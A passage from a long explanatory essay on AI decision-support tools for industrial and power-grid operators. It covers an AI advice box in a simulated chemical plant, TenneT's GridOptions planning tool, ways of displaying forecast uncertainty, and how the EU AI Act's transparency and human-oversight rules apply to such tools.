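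Part of the gain may have come from the early warning rather than the recommendation. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the box displayed the cause of a predicted failure even before an alarm sounded. Without the box, participants who did not notice the falling flow had to wait for the alarm. An earlier alarm with no advice might have saved much of the same time, but the experiment had no group that received only an early warning.

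The test conditions also favoured the software, because its designers had modelled the faults it faced. They considered a model of the whole process infeasible and built a smaller one specifically for the cooling scenario. The results show how the advice can help with faults the software covers, but a working plant will also have others.

Reacting sooner did not clearly lead to a better outcome. Abbas and colleagues compared what finally happened to the plant, such as air entering the tank, a shutdown or an overheated reactor, and found nearly the same results in both groups. The better "overall performance" that both papers report is mostly another measure of speed, because it ranks participants by how quickly they cleared the alarm.

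### Did the advice lower awareness?

Participants who had the advice scored significantly lower on SPAM, in which people answer questions while they work. The groups did not differ significantly on SART, in which people rate their own awareness afterwards. The advice group may have understood less without realizing it.

The difference in situation awareness scores could also come from how the researchers used SPAM. Amazu and colleagues asked three questions in each scenario, usually at 6, 8 and 12 minutes, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. One question was which of two alarms to check first, and why. For the AI system, however, their list has other questions in the same places, such as what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do. If the advice group answered these instead, the two groups' scores are not fully comparable. The scorers would also have known who had the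 advice.

The third question, which was the same for everyone, asked what would change in the system now that the participant had acted, and why. It seems to correspond to the score Mietkiewicz and colleagues call "intervention", which was also significantly lower with the advice. People who had followed an instruction were apparently less able to explain what it would do, so the difference in wording probably does not account for the whole effect.

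Abbas and colleagues analysed the same experiment. In their abstract and conclusion, they claim that the software increased situation awareness, but in their results and discussion they report that it was lower in the advice group. The results deserve more weight, because they agree with the first paper's SPAM scores and nothing in the comparison between the groups supports an increase. The paper also gives the total as 47 participants, but the group sizes as 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

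The claims about workload have a similar problem. The first paper's abstract says the advice can reduce cognitive workload. Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales, and the overall score did not differ significantly (p = 0.59). Only frustration was significantly lower with the advice. If the six scales were independent, at least one would reach significance by chance about 26% of the time. The advice group's heart rate was also lower, but the difference was borderline, and the comparison included only 31 people and did not adjust for their normal heart rates.

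### Over-reliance without wrong advice

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that over-reliance on the advice lowered awareness. They argue that people who worked through a procedure took longer but learned more about the situation. The eye-tracking data partly fit this explanation, since Abbas and colleagues found that the advice group looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures.

But Abbas and colleagues did not deliberately give anyone wrong advice. They treated the suggested settings as ideal for this experiment, so following them was sensible, and the data cannot show who would have followed a bad suggestion. The icing experiments could answer that question for pilots because those researchers varied the accuracy of the aid.

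Within the advice group, people who followed the suggested settings more closely tended to score higher on SPAM, the opposite of what we would expect if reliance lowered awareness. Perhaps the more careful students both understood the plant and copied the numbers accurately. If the SPAM questions were about the suggestion, reading it closely would also have raised scores.

Another participant mainly used the procedures, strayed from the suggested settings and failed to recover the plant, yet gave the AI a higher trust score than a participant who followed it. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot establish whether an operator followed the AI.

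A better test could use the faulty flow meter. The tank would be working normally, the meter would read low, and the box would display advice to raise the nitrogen flow. Researchers could then count how many people checked the pressure before acting, with and without the advice. They would need working operators as well as students, because the wider dispute over automation and awareness depends partly on whether experience protects people from losing awareness.

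Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators rely on the advice when time is short and otherwise work through the procedures. This is reasonable, but operators first have to know how much time they have.

### A what-if display for the tank

Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose a what-if display that would let operators see the likely consequences of following the advice. They did not build or test one. The influence diagram makes it fairly easy, since it already calculates what follows from each decision. Suppose that the tank is at 99,800 pascals and losing 500 a minute, that halving the pump power halves this loss, and that raising the nitrogen flow makes the pressure climb by 300 a minute. The display could then show:

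| Action | Projected pressure |
|---|---|
| None | Below 96,800 after 6 minutes |
| Halve the pump power now | 97,300 after 10 minutes, still falling |
| Raise the nitrogen flow now | Back above 101,200 after 5 minutes |
| Raise the nitrogen flow in 3 minutes | Falls to 98,300, then reaches 100,400 after 10 minutes |

The last row may be the most useful because it shows that the operator can take three minutes to confirm the fault. The operator needs to know this to choose between following the advice at once and working through the procedure. The first row also removes the hidden assumption that somebody will act.

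Such a display would project the same result for a flow of 4.5 as for 6.5, because the diagram works with intervals and both values lie between 4 and 7. An operator therefore could not use it to check whether the network's 5.6 was a good choice. Narrower intervals would help, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that the probability tables then become too large to compute in reasonable time.

All the projections would also depend on the same diagnosis, so if the flow meter were wrong, every row would be wrong. The pilots on the Cheyenne flight also had what-if displays, and several still chose the route between the storms because each projection treated the forecast as certain. A tank display should let the operator change the assumed fault as well as the action. The operator could then switch the fault to "flow meter reads low", for example, and compare the projections for both faults with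 the measured pressure over the next minute.

### Predicting when the operator will fail

In *Managing the unexpected*, a later study with this simulator, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used data from all 92 participants to predict whether the operators themselves would respond correctly to an alarm. Eye trackers and caps that record brain activity are too intrusive for daily work, so the team looked for predictors in records that a plant can keep anyway, such as how soon someone acts, which alarms they acknowledge and how many procedures and plant diagrams they open. A regression selected the most informative measures, and a Bayesian network combined them and could still make a prediction when some were missing. Amazu and colleagues report that some of the measures predicted whether an operator would respond correctly.

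Abbas and colleagues had tried a related method, a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of observations. They report that it predicted failure in the cooling scenario with 95.8% accuracy, often well in advance. They do not describe testing the model on people whose data were not used to build it, so the figure may be too high.

Even if the model's accuracy held up in a real plant, most of its warnings could be false if failures are rare. For example, if operators fail to handle 1% of disturbances, and the model correctly classifies 95.8% of both failures and successes, about 19% of its warnings will be correct.

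Abbas and colleagues suggest using such a warning to prompt the operator, inform a supervisor or request permission to automate the recovery, and they acknowledge the ethical problem of disclosing an operator's state. A supervisor who sees "likely to fail" may take over from an operator who is opening many diagrams to be thorough. It would be safer to show the observation behind the warning, such as "low-pressure alarm active for four minutes, no control action yet", which both the supervisor and the operator can check.

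### Asking questions instead of reading a dashboard

Operators can also find out about assumptions by asking a language model. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a conversational assistant or an ordinary dashboard of charts and tables for three manufacturing tasks. The harder tasks required people to find and combine more pieces of information.

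The assistant reduced perceived workload overall and saved time on easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither interface was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer the assistant as the only basis for later decisions. Their self-rated ability to work with data made no reliable difference.

A likely reason is that a conversation gives one answer at a time, while a dashboard shows the readings together, which makes them easier to compare. Figliè and colleagues therefore recommend combining conversation with a visual overview and evidence that people can verify. In the formaldehyde plant, an operator might ask why the box recommends manual control and get the answer "flow is low although automatic mode is on", with the flow and pressure trends still visible beside it.

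The participants were not control room operators, and the data in their tasks did not change while they worked. In a plant, an answer can be out of date by the time the operator has finished reading it, so each answer should show the time of the data it used. An operator also has to know that there is something to ask. An operator whose display shows "monitor the plant" is unlikely to ask whether the software covers the compressor, so the display should show what the software covers without the operator having to ask.

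### Trials in working plants

A trial in a working refinery could test such tools on experienced crews over months, which none of these experiments did. A supplier will probably want to report how many minutes before an alarm its software warned the operators, but that figure means little without the number of false warnings, which is hard to count once operators act on the warnings.

The refinery could hide the software's warnings from the crew for the first few months. Engineers would compare the warnings with what happened and learn how often the crew had noticed the problem first. Once the crew could see the warnings, the company could repeat the awareness questions and the simulated meter fault at intervals to find out whether crews still checked the pressure after a year of good advice.

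## TenneT's GridOptions tool: several plans for an uncertain grid

Senior operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, use a tool called GridOptions. It shows them several plans for the next day and lets them choose, whereas the suggestion box in the simulated chemical plant gave one instruction at a time. The tool's designers argue that offering a choice keeps operators from relying on the tool too much or too little. They have tested whether operators can use it, but not whether it has this effect. Each plan depends on a forecast, and a plan that looks best under one forecast can overload a line under another.

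### Congestion, N-1 and switching

A grid is congested when a line or transformer would have to carry more power than its limit. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that congestion already prevents some Dutch customers from getting new or larger connections and regularly forces TenneT to postpone maintenance.

Operators have to keep flows within limits even if something breaks. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must withstand the loss of any one element, a margin that FirstEnergy's operators lost in 2003 without knowing it. Suppose that two identical lines run side by side, each with a limit of 500 MW and a flow of 300 MW. Each is at 60% of its limit. If one trips, the other has to carry all 600 MW, or 120%. For a whole grid,

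N-1 loading is the highest loading on any line after the loss of any single element, where loading is the flow on the line divided by its limit.

The two lines have an N-1 loading of 120%, although neither is overloaded now. Koster's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), is based partly on observations in a TenneT control room. It reports that operators sometimes accept an N-1 loading of 100% to 120% for a while, betting that the failure that would cause an overload will not happen.

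One remedy is redispatch, in which TenneT pays some producers to generate less, but this requires lengthy communication with them. A cheaper remedy is to switch connections inside a substation, where lines connect to metal bars called busbars and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two, so power takes different paths through the network, which can relieve an overloaded line. However, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* that open couplers make the network more complex. Switching also wears the equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error.

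### How GridOptions finds its plans

A GridOptions plan specifies the layout of the grid for every hour of a day. Operators analyse the next day's grid the evening before, so the designers allowed the calculation about an hour. The first version covered nine substations in one part of the 110-kilovolt grid. Its full procedure has five steps:

1. Calculate the flows for every permitted layout and every hour with a fast approximation. A permitted layout has at most three open couplers.
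2. Keep layouts that stay within the limits, giving preference to those that do so for many hours in a row.
3. Join these layouts into plans for the whole day, and search for the best plans under many random weightings of loading, switching and complexity.
4. Group the plans by the substations they use, and pick a few good ones from each group. This usually leaves 20 to 30.
5. Recalculate the flows for those plans with the more accurate software that TenneT already uses in operation.

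The third step looks for good plans and the fourth for plans that differ from each other. Random weights are useful because a single fixed set would settle the trade-offs before the operator saw them. Suppose plan P gives an N-1 loading of 85% and changes the layout five times, while plan Q gives 97% and changes it once. If each change counts as much as w percentage points of loading, P scores 85 + 5w and Q scores 97 + w. The lower score is better, so P is preferred when w is below 3 and Q when w is above 3.

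Choosing the plan with the lowest weighted score can still miss a reasonable compromise. A plan R with a loading of 92% and three changes scores 92 + 3w, which is not the lowest score for any value of w. GridOptions keeps several of the best plans for each set of weights, so it may still include R.

Groeneveld and colleagues later developed a method that finds every trade-off within set limits on switching and open couplers. They tested it on one very congested day, when the N-1 loading would have peaked at 144% with every coupler closed. They looked for Pareto-optimal plans, where no other plan does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. They found about 163.8 million such plans, but only 83 different combinations of scores. One plan brought the loading down to about 80% with five changes of layout, and another kept it below 100% with a single change.

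They also ran an evolutionary search, a common shortcut for problems of this size, and it found no plan below 100%. An operator who relied on that search might have paid for unnecessary redispatch. The comparison did not include GridOptions, so it does not show how many good plans that tool misses.

Plans with the same scores can present different practical problems. One may need a switch that nobody can operate remotely, while another may use a substation where a maintenance crew is working. This is a good reason to show operators plans that differ in where and when switching takes place, even if their scores are the same.

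### What operators see

The dashboard opens with the default plan, in which every coupler stays closed. For each hour it shows the highest loading on the grid as it stands and the highest N-1 loading, coloured yellow or red above certain thresholds. It also shows how many substations the plan changes and how many couplers are open. Operators can add other plans to the table, sort and filter them, look up individual lines for a given hour, and view the switch positions in each substation. A plan is better if it has lower loading and needs less switching.

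Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. This reduction is calculated, and achieving it depends on the forecast being right and the operator carrying out the plan. It does not measure whether operators made better decisions.

With 25 plans, 24 hours and four figures per hour, the full table would hold 2,400 numbers. Operators also have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, and the designers worried that a new set every day would overload them. The calculations were also slow. For these reasons, TenneT used a fixed shortlist of plans in the first deployment, and the software tested them against each day's forecast. Engineers would revise the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

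The shortlist gives operators time to learn each plan's weaknesses, but on an unusual day the best plan may not be on it. The dashboard should therefore label the top plan "best of 12 prepared plans" rather than "best plan", since an operator could otherwise conclude that nothing better exists.

### What the user evaluation measured

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested GridOptions with its eight users, all senior operators (*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, 2025). Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered a questionnaire about trust. Three also did some broader tasks freely and rated their workload and the tool's usability. All scores run from 0 to 100.

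| Measure | Operators | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust and acceptance | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0.0 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 3 | 100 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Working operators can evidently navigate the tool, and their results are stronger evidence of this than the same results from students would be.

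The other scores are harder to interpret. The researchers chose two of the three operators for the broader tasks because those two had done very well on the small ones, so the usability score may be too high. A workload of zero suggests the tasks were too easy to show how demanding the tool would be on a difficult day. No group worked without GridOptions, so the evaluation cannot show that the tool improved anyone's decisions, speed or situation awareness.

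Viebahn and colleagues say that offering evidence for and against a range of options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), which Viebahn co-wrote, makes the same claim in almost the same words, and neither paper tests it. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never offered a less than ideal solution in their evaluation. Without such cases, nobody can tell whether operators would reject a bad plan.

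The design may help, because in the recorded sessions operators studied the default plan and found the overloaded lines before adding the tool's other plans. So they had some understanding of the problem before they saw a remedy, unlike the pilots who got a proposed route at the start of each case. But as on the flight from Cheyenne, the plans share a forecast, and comparing them does not show how uncertain it is.

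TenneT could test the claim with a simulated day on which the forecast omits a large solar park. Operators would study the default plan and write down their own remedy, then open the tool's plans and make a final choice. Comparing the two answers would show whether operators could tell good plans from bad ones.

### An overload that was not in the forecast

Koster spent two half shifts in a TenneT control room and saw how such a day can unfold. A senior operator noticed that the loading on one part of the grid had reached 110%, although the forecast showed no congestion there. He watched it, looked for nearby equipment that could provide relief, and began to act when the loading reached 120%. He simulated two ways of rerouting the power, but neither worked well enough.

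Redispatch would have taken too long, so he isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload but left the area unable to withstand another failure. He then arranged for two producers to reduce their output. He also searched several programs for the cause. One facility had declared that it would produce nothing, but it was producing 70 MW.

Every plan based on that forecast would have included the wrong declaration. Koster found that new forecasts arrived only every one to three hours and did not show why congestion was expected, so operators had to compare them with live data by hand. A display that showed declared and measured production side by side, for example "declared 0 MW, measured 70 MW", could have spared operators part of this work and would have helped them more than another 20 plans.

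### Different plans for different time frames

Operators know more about the next ten minutes than about tomorrow afternoon, but they have less time to plan for them. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes a redesign of GridOptions based on this difference. Information currently flows only from the tool to the operator, and the redesign would also let operators tell the tool what to look for.

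| Time frame | Forecast uncertainty | What the operator and tool produce |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | Low | One plan to carry out now |
| Within the day | Medium | A staggered plan, with further steps ready if conditions get worse |
| Day ahead | High | A family of plans for each of several diverging forecasts |

In the real-time example, a line fails, leaving the rest of the grid overloaded or close to it. The operator looks at the existing plans and asks for a new search with constraints such as "finish in under five minutes" and "focus on region X". The tool searches for layouts that could withstand a further failure and shows their trade-offs, and the operator chooses one.

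Within the day, the operator can build a plan in stages. If most of the good plans use the same layout at one substation, the operator fixes that layout and uses the tool to find the best layout for a second substation. If some congestion remains, the operator fixes both layouts and searches again. Some actions in the resulting sequence can wait until the forecast becomes clearer. The tool repeats the calculation as new forecasts arrive and alerts the operator if conditions go beyond what the plan can handle.

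For the next day, the tool might show four forecasts that all predict congestion but differ on where it will occur and how severe it will be. The operator picks two and asks for plans for each. The tool then tests the plans made for one forecast against the other. A plan that works under both is a good candidate, though the operator may still wait before committing to it.

Such a test can miss the best compromise. Suppose the best plan for a windy day gives a loading of 80% in wind and 118% in sun, and the best plan for a sunny day gives 112% in wind and 85% in sun. Neither works on both days. A third plan with loadings of 92% in wind and 94% in sun would work on both, but it is not the best for either. The tool will find it only if it keeps several plans from each search or searches for a plan under both forecasts at once.

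Operators' constraints also become model assumptions. If the operator limits the search to region X, the tool will not find a simple remedy in the next region. A colleague who takes over later may not know about the limit, so the result should carry a label such as "region X only; search stopped after five minutes".

Koster and colleagues present all of this as a design proposal. They based it on two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud, and illustrated it with a prototype interface. The interface shows a timeline of expected congestion up to 48 hours ahead, the operator's saved plans, and a record of each search. They report no test of whether operators plan better with it.

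### Two plans under four forecasts

An invented example shows why operators should see how each plan performs under each forecast. Each figure is the highest N-1 loading of the day. In forecast 4, strong wind arrives early.

| Plan | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 | Forecast 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 84% | 90% | 118% | 93% |
| B | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 97.5% |

A tool that ranked the plans by average loading would put A first, but one that ranked them by their worst result would put B first. A exceeds the limit under forecast 4, while B stays below it under all four forecasts. An operator who saw only "1. Plan A, 2. Plan B" would not know that the order depends on which measure the tool used.

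The ranking also depends on how likely each forecast is. The average of 93% gives each forecast a weight of 25%. Let p be the probability of forecast 4, and suppose that the other three are equally likely. The average loadings are then

A: 84.7 × (1 − p) + 118p

B: 97 × (1 − p) + 99p.

Plan A has the lower average loading until p reaches about 39%. An operator who chose by average loading would therefore accept a one in three chance of breaking the N-1 limit in exchange for lower loadings on the other days. This makes little sense, because a loading of 80% is not much more useful than one of 96% if both are safe.

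Comparing costs is more sensible. Suppose that B requires TenneT to postpone maintenance at a cost of €4,000, while A would require €40,000 of redispatch if forecast 4 came true. B is then cheaper on average when p is above 10%. An operator who particularly wants to avoid emergency redispatch might choose B even at 5%. A ranked list also reflects an attitude to risk, but doesn't show the operator which one.

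The table of plans against forecasts leaves these judgements to the operator. Unlike a ranking, it also prompts the operator to consider whether they could start with A and adjust the plan if the wind arrives early. Suppose that opening one more coupler at noon would reduce the loading under forecast 4 from 118% to 97%. This staggered plan is then better than B under all four forecasts, but it depends on somebody noticing the wind in time and on the coupler working. The display should show both results: "97% if switched by 12:00, otherwise 118%".

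B looks safe partly because the four forecasts predict similar loadings for it. If they share an error and every flow is 5% higher than predicted, B's loadings become 101%, 102%, 103% and 104%. B then exceeds the limit under every forecast, while A still exceeds it under only one. The facility's undeclared 70 MW could cause this kind of error. Forecasts that differ only in the weather do not cover such errors, so operators also need to see how much margin a plan has left.

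Much of the technical work still lacks this kind of comparison. Groeneveld and colleagues treat the forecast as fixed and acknowledge that errors in it can affect the plans. Their 83 trade-offs therefore all assume the same forecast. Even with perfect optimisation, an operator would have to repeat the calculation for other forecasts to find out which plans still work.

### Drawing forecasts as paths or bands

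Numbers in a table show the day's worst hour but not how the loading develops. A chart can show that development by drawing each forecast as a separate path, or by shading a band that contains most of them. Showing the uncertainty is probably worthwhile. Koster cites work by Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) in which even non-experts made better judgements when they were shown the uncertainty than when they were shown a single forecast.

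Weather services face the same choice when they show where a hurricane may go. They can draw many possible tracks or a cone that widens with time. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared these displays in experiments with students. People could misread the widening cone as a growing storm. The separate tracks gave them a better idea of the overall spread, but when they judged the danger at one place, they could give too much weight to a single track that passed over it.

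Grid operators know the grid far better than students know hurricanes, but they could make similar mistakes. An operator may read a widening band as a rising load, when it only means the forecast is less certain. With separate paths, an operator may take one line that crosses the limit as a prediction of an overload, or assume that the load cannot fall between two paths. Four paths also look equally likely, even if the forecasters consider one improbable.

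Bands also don't show whether several lines would overload under the same forecast. For example, line 1 might overload only if it is windy, and line 2 only if it is sunny and calm. If the display draws a band for each line, both bands cross the limit, and an operator may prepare for two overloads at once. The operator can see that the overloads belong to different forecasts if the display instead draws a path for each forecast, using the same colour for that forecast on both lines.

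A band can also be too reassuring about a whole day, much as the chance of an overload at one moment understates the chance over two hours. If the actual loading has a 90% chance of falling within the band in each hour, its chance of staying there for all 24 hours is usually lower, and is only about 8% if the hourly errors are independent.

For the four forecasts in the example, separate labelled paths are probably better, with the probability of each beside its label. With 50 forecasts, the paths would be hard to tell apart, and a band with a few selected paths on top might work better. TenneT would have to test this with its own operators, since the hurricane experiments involved neither operators nor a choice between plans.

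### Other assistants for grid operators

RTE, the French transmission grid operator, has proposed an assistant with a wider scope than GridOptions. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) describe operators who supervise dozens of screens, explore solutions mostly by hand and check them in a simulator. The assistant would bring everything into one interface, which they call hypervision. It would help operators decide which task to deal with first and show information and recommendations only for that task.

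This would reduce the load on operators, but like Vista at NASA, the assistant could hide the readings that would reveal its mistake. Marot and colleagues worried about over-reliance and loss of skill, and wanted operators to keep solving problems by hand and to train regularly. GridOptions is much narrower, but TenneT has put it into use, while the RTE paper sets out a vision and guidelines for building the assistant.

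AI4REALNET, a European research project that funded the GridOptions redesign, covers railways and air traffic as well as power grids. Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out the project's general framework, which includes support beyond explaining recommendations. For example, a tool could require operators to contribute to a solution, or show them patterns in their own decisions. A senior operator might learn that she nearly always picks the plan with the fewest switches, even when its margin is small. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe an earlier proposal by Marot and others for an assistant that alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low, so that the operator has time to take over before the situation becomes urgent.

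Most such tools are still some way from routine use. A project report from NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, found that software for optimising grid layouts was promising but used only in test environments or for limited control room support. It also found that the user interfaces were underdeveloped and that the tools were not integrated with operators' main control systems. ERCOT's white paper likewise described recommendations for Texas operators only as a possibility.

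### More options when time is short

Additional plans are most useful the evening before, when operators can study them. During a congestion event, Koster saw operators concentrate on the immediate problem, and information about longer-term issues hindered them. Some at times watched only the bar charts of line loading.

The value of examining extra plans can fall quickly. Suppose the relief from different plans is spread evenly between 0 and 20 percentage points, and an operator examines n of them in random order at one minute each. The best plan examined provides 20n / (n + 1) points on average, which is 15 points after three plans, 18.2 after ten and 19.2 after 25. If the loading rises by half a point every minute, examining ten plans instead of three gains 3.2 points of relief, but the loading rises by 3.5 points in the extra seven minutes. Going from ten to 25 gains one more point of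 relief while the loading rises by another 7.5.

Software can instantly sort the plans by relief, so no operator would search at random. But operators still need time to check things the software has no data on, such as whether a crew is working at the substation. The more plans they seriously consider, the longer this takes.

Showing a single plan in real time avoids this delay, but it brings back the problem of people building their whole analysis around an early recommendation. The risk is smaller if operators helped to prepare the plan, because they would already know its weaknesses from the day before and would only have to check that its assumptions still hold. For plan A, the screen could show "prepared yesterday; safe unless wind exceeds forecast 3", with the measured wind beside it and plan B one click away.

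Unexpected events, such as the undeclared 70 MW, will still leave operators without a prepared plan. Showing two contrasting plans may then be a reasonable compromise, for example one that acts fastest and one that keeps the N-1 margin. The display should also show the result of waiting five minutes, as the what-if table did for the methanol tank.

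## The EU AI Act: what operators must be able to understand

TenneT decided for itself what GridOptions would show its operators, but from 2 December 2027 the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will set requirements for some control room tools. The Act places its main duties on the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. A grid company that builds a tool for its own control room is both provider and deployer.

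The Act's detailed rules on information and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. A company using any other AI tool must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the Act does not require the display to show the model's assumptions.

### Safety components in critical infrastructure

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This includes such systems in a grid control room but not in a formaldehyde plant, although the plant's AI could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product. Another point covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, which includes software like Copenhagen's.

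The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, reworded the definition of a safety component. In the official text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a component qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

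Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly than the definition does, as systems that "directly protect" physical integrity or health and safety. The definition does not contain the word "directly", and much of the uncertainty about advisory tools comes from how much weight to give that word.

### A system that trips lines and an indicator that warns

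A machine learning system that monitors a power line and disconnects it when it predicts damage is almost certainly a safety component. Its purpose is to protect people and equipment, and its failures can do harm. If it leaves a hot line in service, the line may sag into a tree, and an unnecessary disconnection may overload other lines. A conventional relay that opens a switch at a fixed current would fall outside the Act, because it only follows rules that people wrote and is not AI.

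The overload indicator that read 4.8% is much harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include practical examples. Some of the infrastructure examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support classifying the indicator as high-risk, while others count against it.

| Draft example | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
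|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Warns a grid control centre of an impending outage | No | One precaution among several; a false warning causes no outage |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example over 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm, although errors can affect grid stability |
| Predicts sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Meets the definition of a safety component |
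| Recognizes heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Yes | A missed object could lead to a collapse with people on the bridge |

An overload indicator resembles both the first example and the second. The reasoning for the second covers only false warnings, while the reasoning for the bridge covers a danger that the system misses. An indicator can also miss an overload, and operators may then be less likely to find it themselves, as Metzger and Parasuraman found with air traffic controllers. The Commission would presumably answer that a grid has other safeguards, but that answer holds only as long as operators keep using them.

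A purely advisory indicator is probably not high-risk under the current draft, but a provider should not rely on the word "advisory". Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that, under the draft, human involvement in a decision does not in itself keep a system out of the high-risk category. A restriction in the terms of use is also not enough if the marketing promotes a high-risk use. A vendor that advertises its indicator as protection against blackouts would have trouble arguing that the indicator has no safety function.

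Safety engineers might draw the line elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, propose a framework for the oil and gas industry. It covers both AI that shuts down equipment, which is itself a safety barrier, and AI that supports operators, which affects how well they carry out safety-critical tasks. They argue that the AI Act is mostly suited to civil and ethical impacts and may cover only part of the risk of a major accident.

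### The exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system that falls within Annex III can still escape the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
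- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The trip system meets none of these conditions, because it makes and carries out the decision. The provider of an overload indicator could argue that calculating a probability is preparatory, but the indicator is useful only if it influences what operators do, and an amber symbol that prompts them to shift generation influences the outcome quite directly. A provider may have a better case under the second condition for a critiquing program that comments on a finished plan, provided that nobody relies on the program to catch dangerous plans.

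According to Legal 500, a provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment and register the system. The exemption never applies to profiling, which broadly means the automated evaluation of a person. Amazu and colleagues tried to predict whether an individual operator would fail to handle an alarm, and a tool that does this could well count as profiling.

### What belongs in the manual and what belongs on the screen

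Article 13 has two main requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. These instructions have to cover, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose
- its level of accuracy, the metrics used, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
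- known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, specifications for the input data
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output
- the measures for human oversight

The Act does not prescribe which accuracy metrics to report. If the provider of software like Copenhagen's reported the share of cardiac arrests the software detects but not the share of its alerts that are false, the instructions would omit what dispatchers most need to know and would hardly be complete.

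The AI Act lists what the manual must contain but not what the screen must show. Requirements for the screen follow from the general design duty in Article 13 and from Article 14, which calls for appropriate human-machine interface tools so that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The table applies both articles to the overload indicator, assuming it is high-risk, so the last column is partly interpretation.

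| Information | In the instructions? | On the screen? |
|---|---|---|
| 22% of alerts were correct in tests | Yes, if this is a metric used to test accuracy | Not expressly required |
| Accuracy falls in severe storms | Yes, if known or foreseeable | Not expressly required |
| "5%" means at any time within two hours | Yes | Probably, if operators might misread it |
| The alert threshold assumes that an overload costs €200,000 | Probably, to explain the colour | Not expressly required |
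| The latest data are 40 minutes old | No, only the normal update interval | Probably, so that operators can detect a malfunction |

A manual can describe how a system may fail, but it can't alert operators when the system does fail. FirstEnergy's operators needed to know that their alarm software had stopped that afternoon. A provider that puts everything in the instructions would probably violate Article 14, but an inspector would have to show that operators could not oversee the system without the missing information. A rule that explicitly required this information would be easier to enforce.

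Control room guidance already goes into this detail. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, to review the displays, alarms and controls of nuclear plants. For example, it recommends that displays of critical plant variables indicate whether the data are valid, which a reviewer can check by looking at the screen. Unlike the AI Act, which is binding and applies to many industries, NUREG-0700 is guidance for nuclear plants. A European provider could still use it as a checklist, but following it would not prove compliance with the Act.

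### Human oversight and automation bias

Article 14 divides oversight measures into those that the provider builds into the system, where technically feasible, and those that it identifies for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system so that the people who oversee it can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and malfunctions
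- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on output automatically
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state

The provision on automation bias is the weakest of these if a provider can satisfy it with a warning. Awareness of the bias may not prevent the error, since several pilots on the flight from Cheyenne worked out an alternative to the program's poor route and still chose the program's. The duty to enable correct interpretation may be more effective, because it gives a provider reason to test whether operators understand the display.

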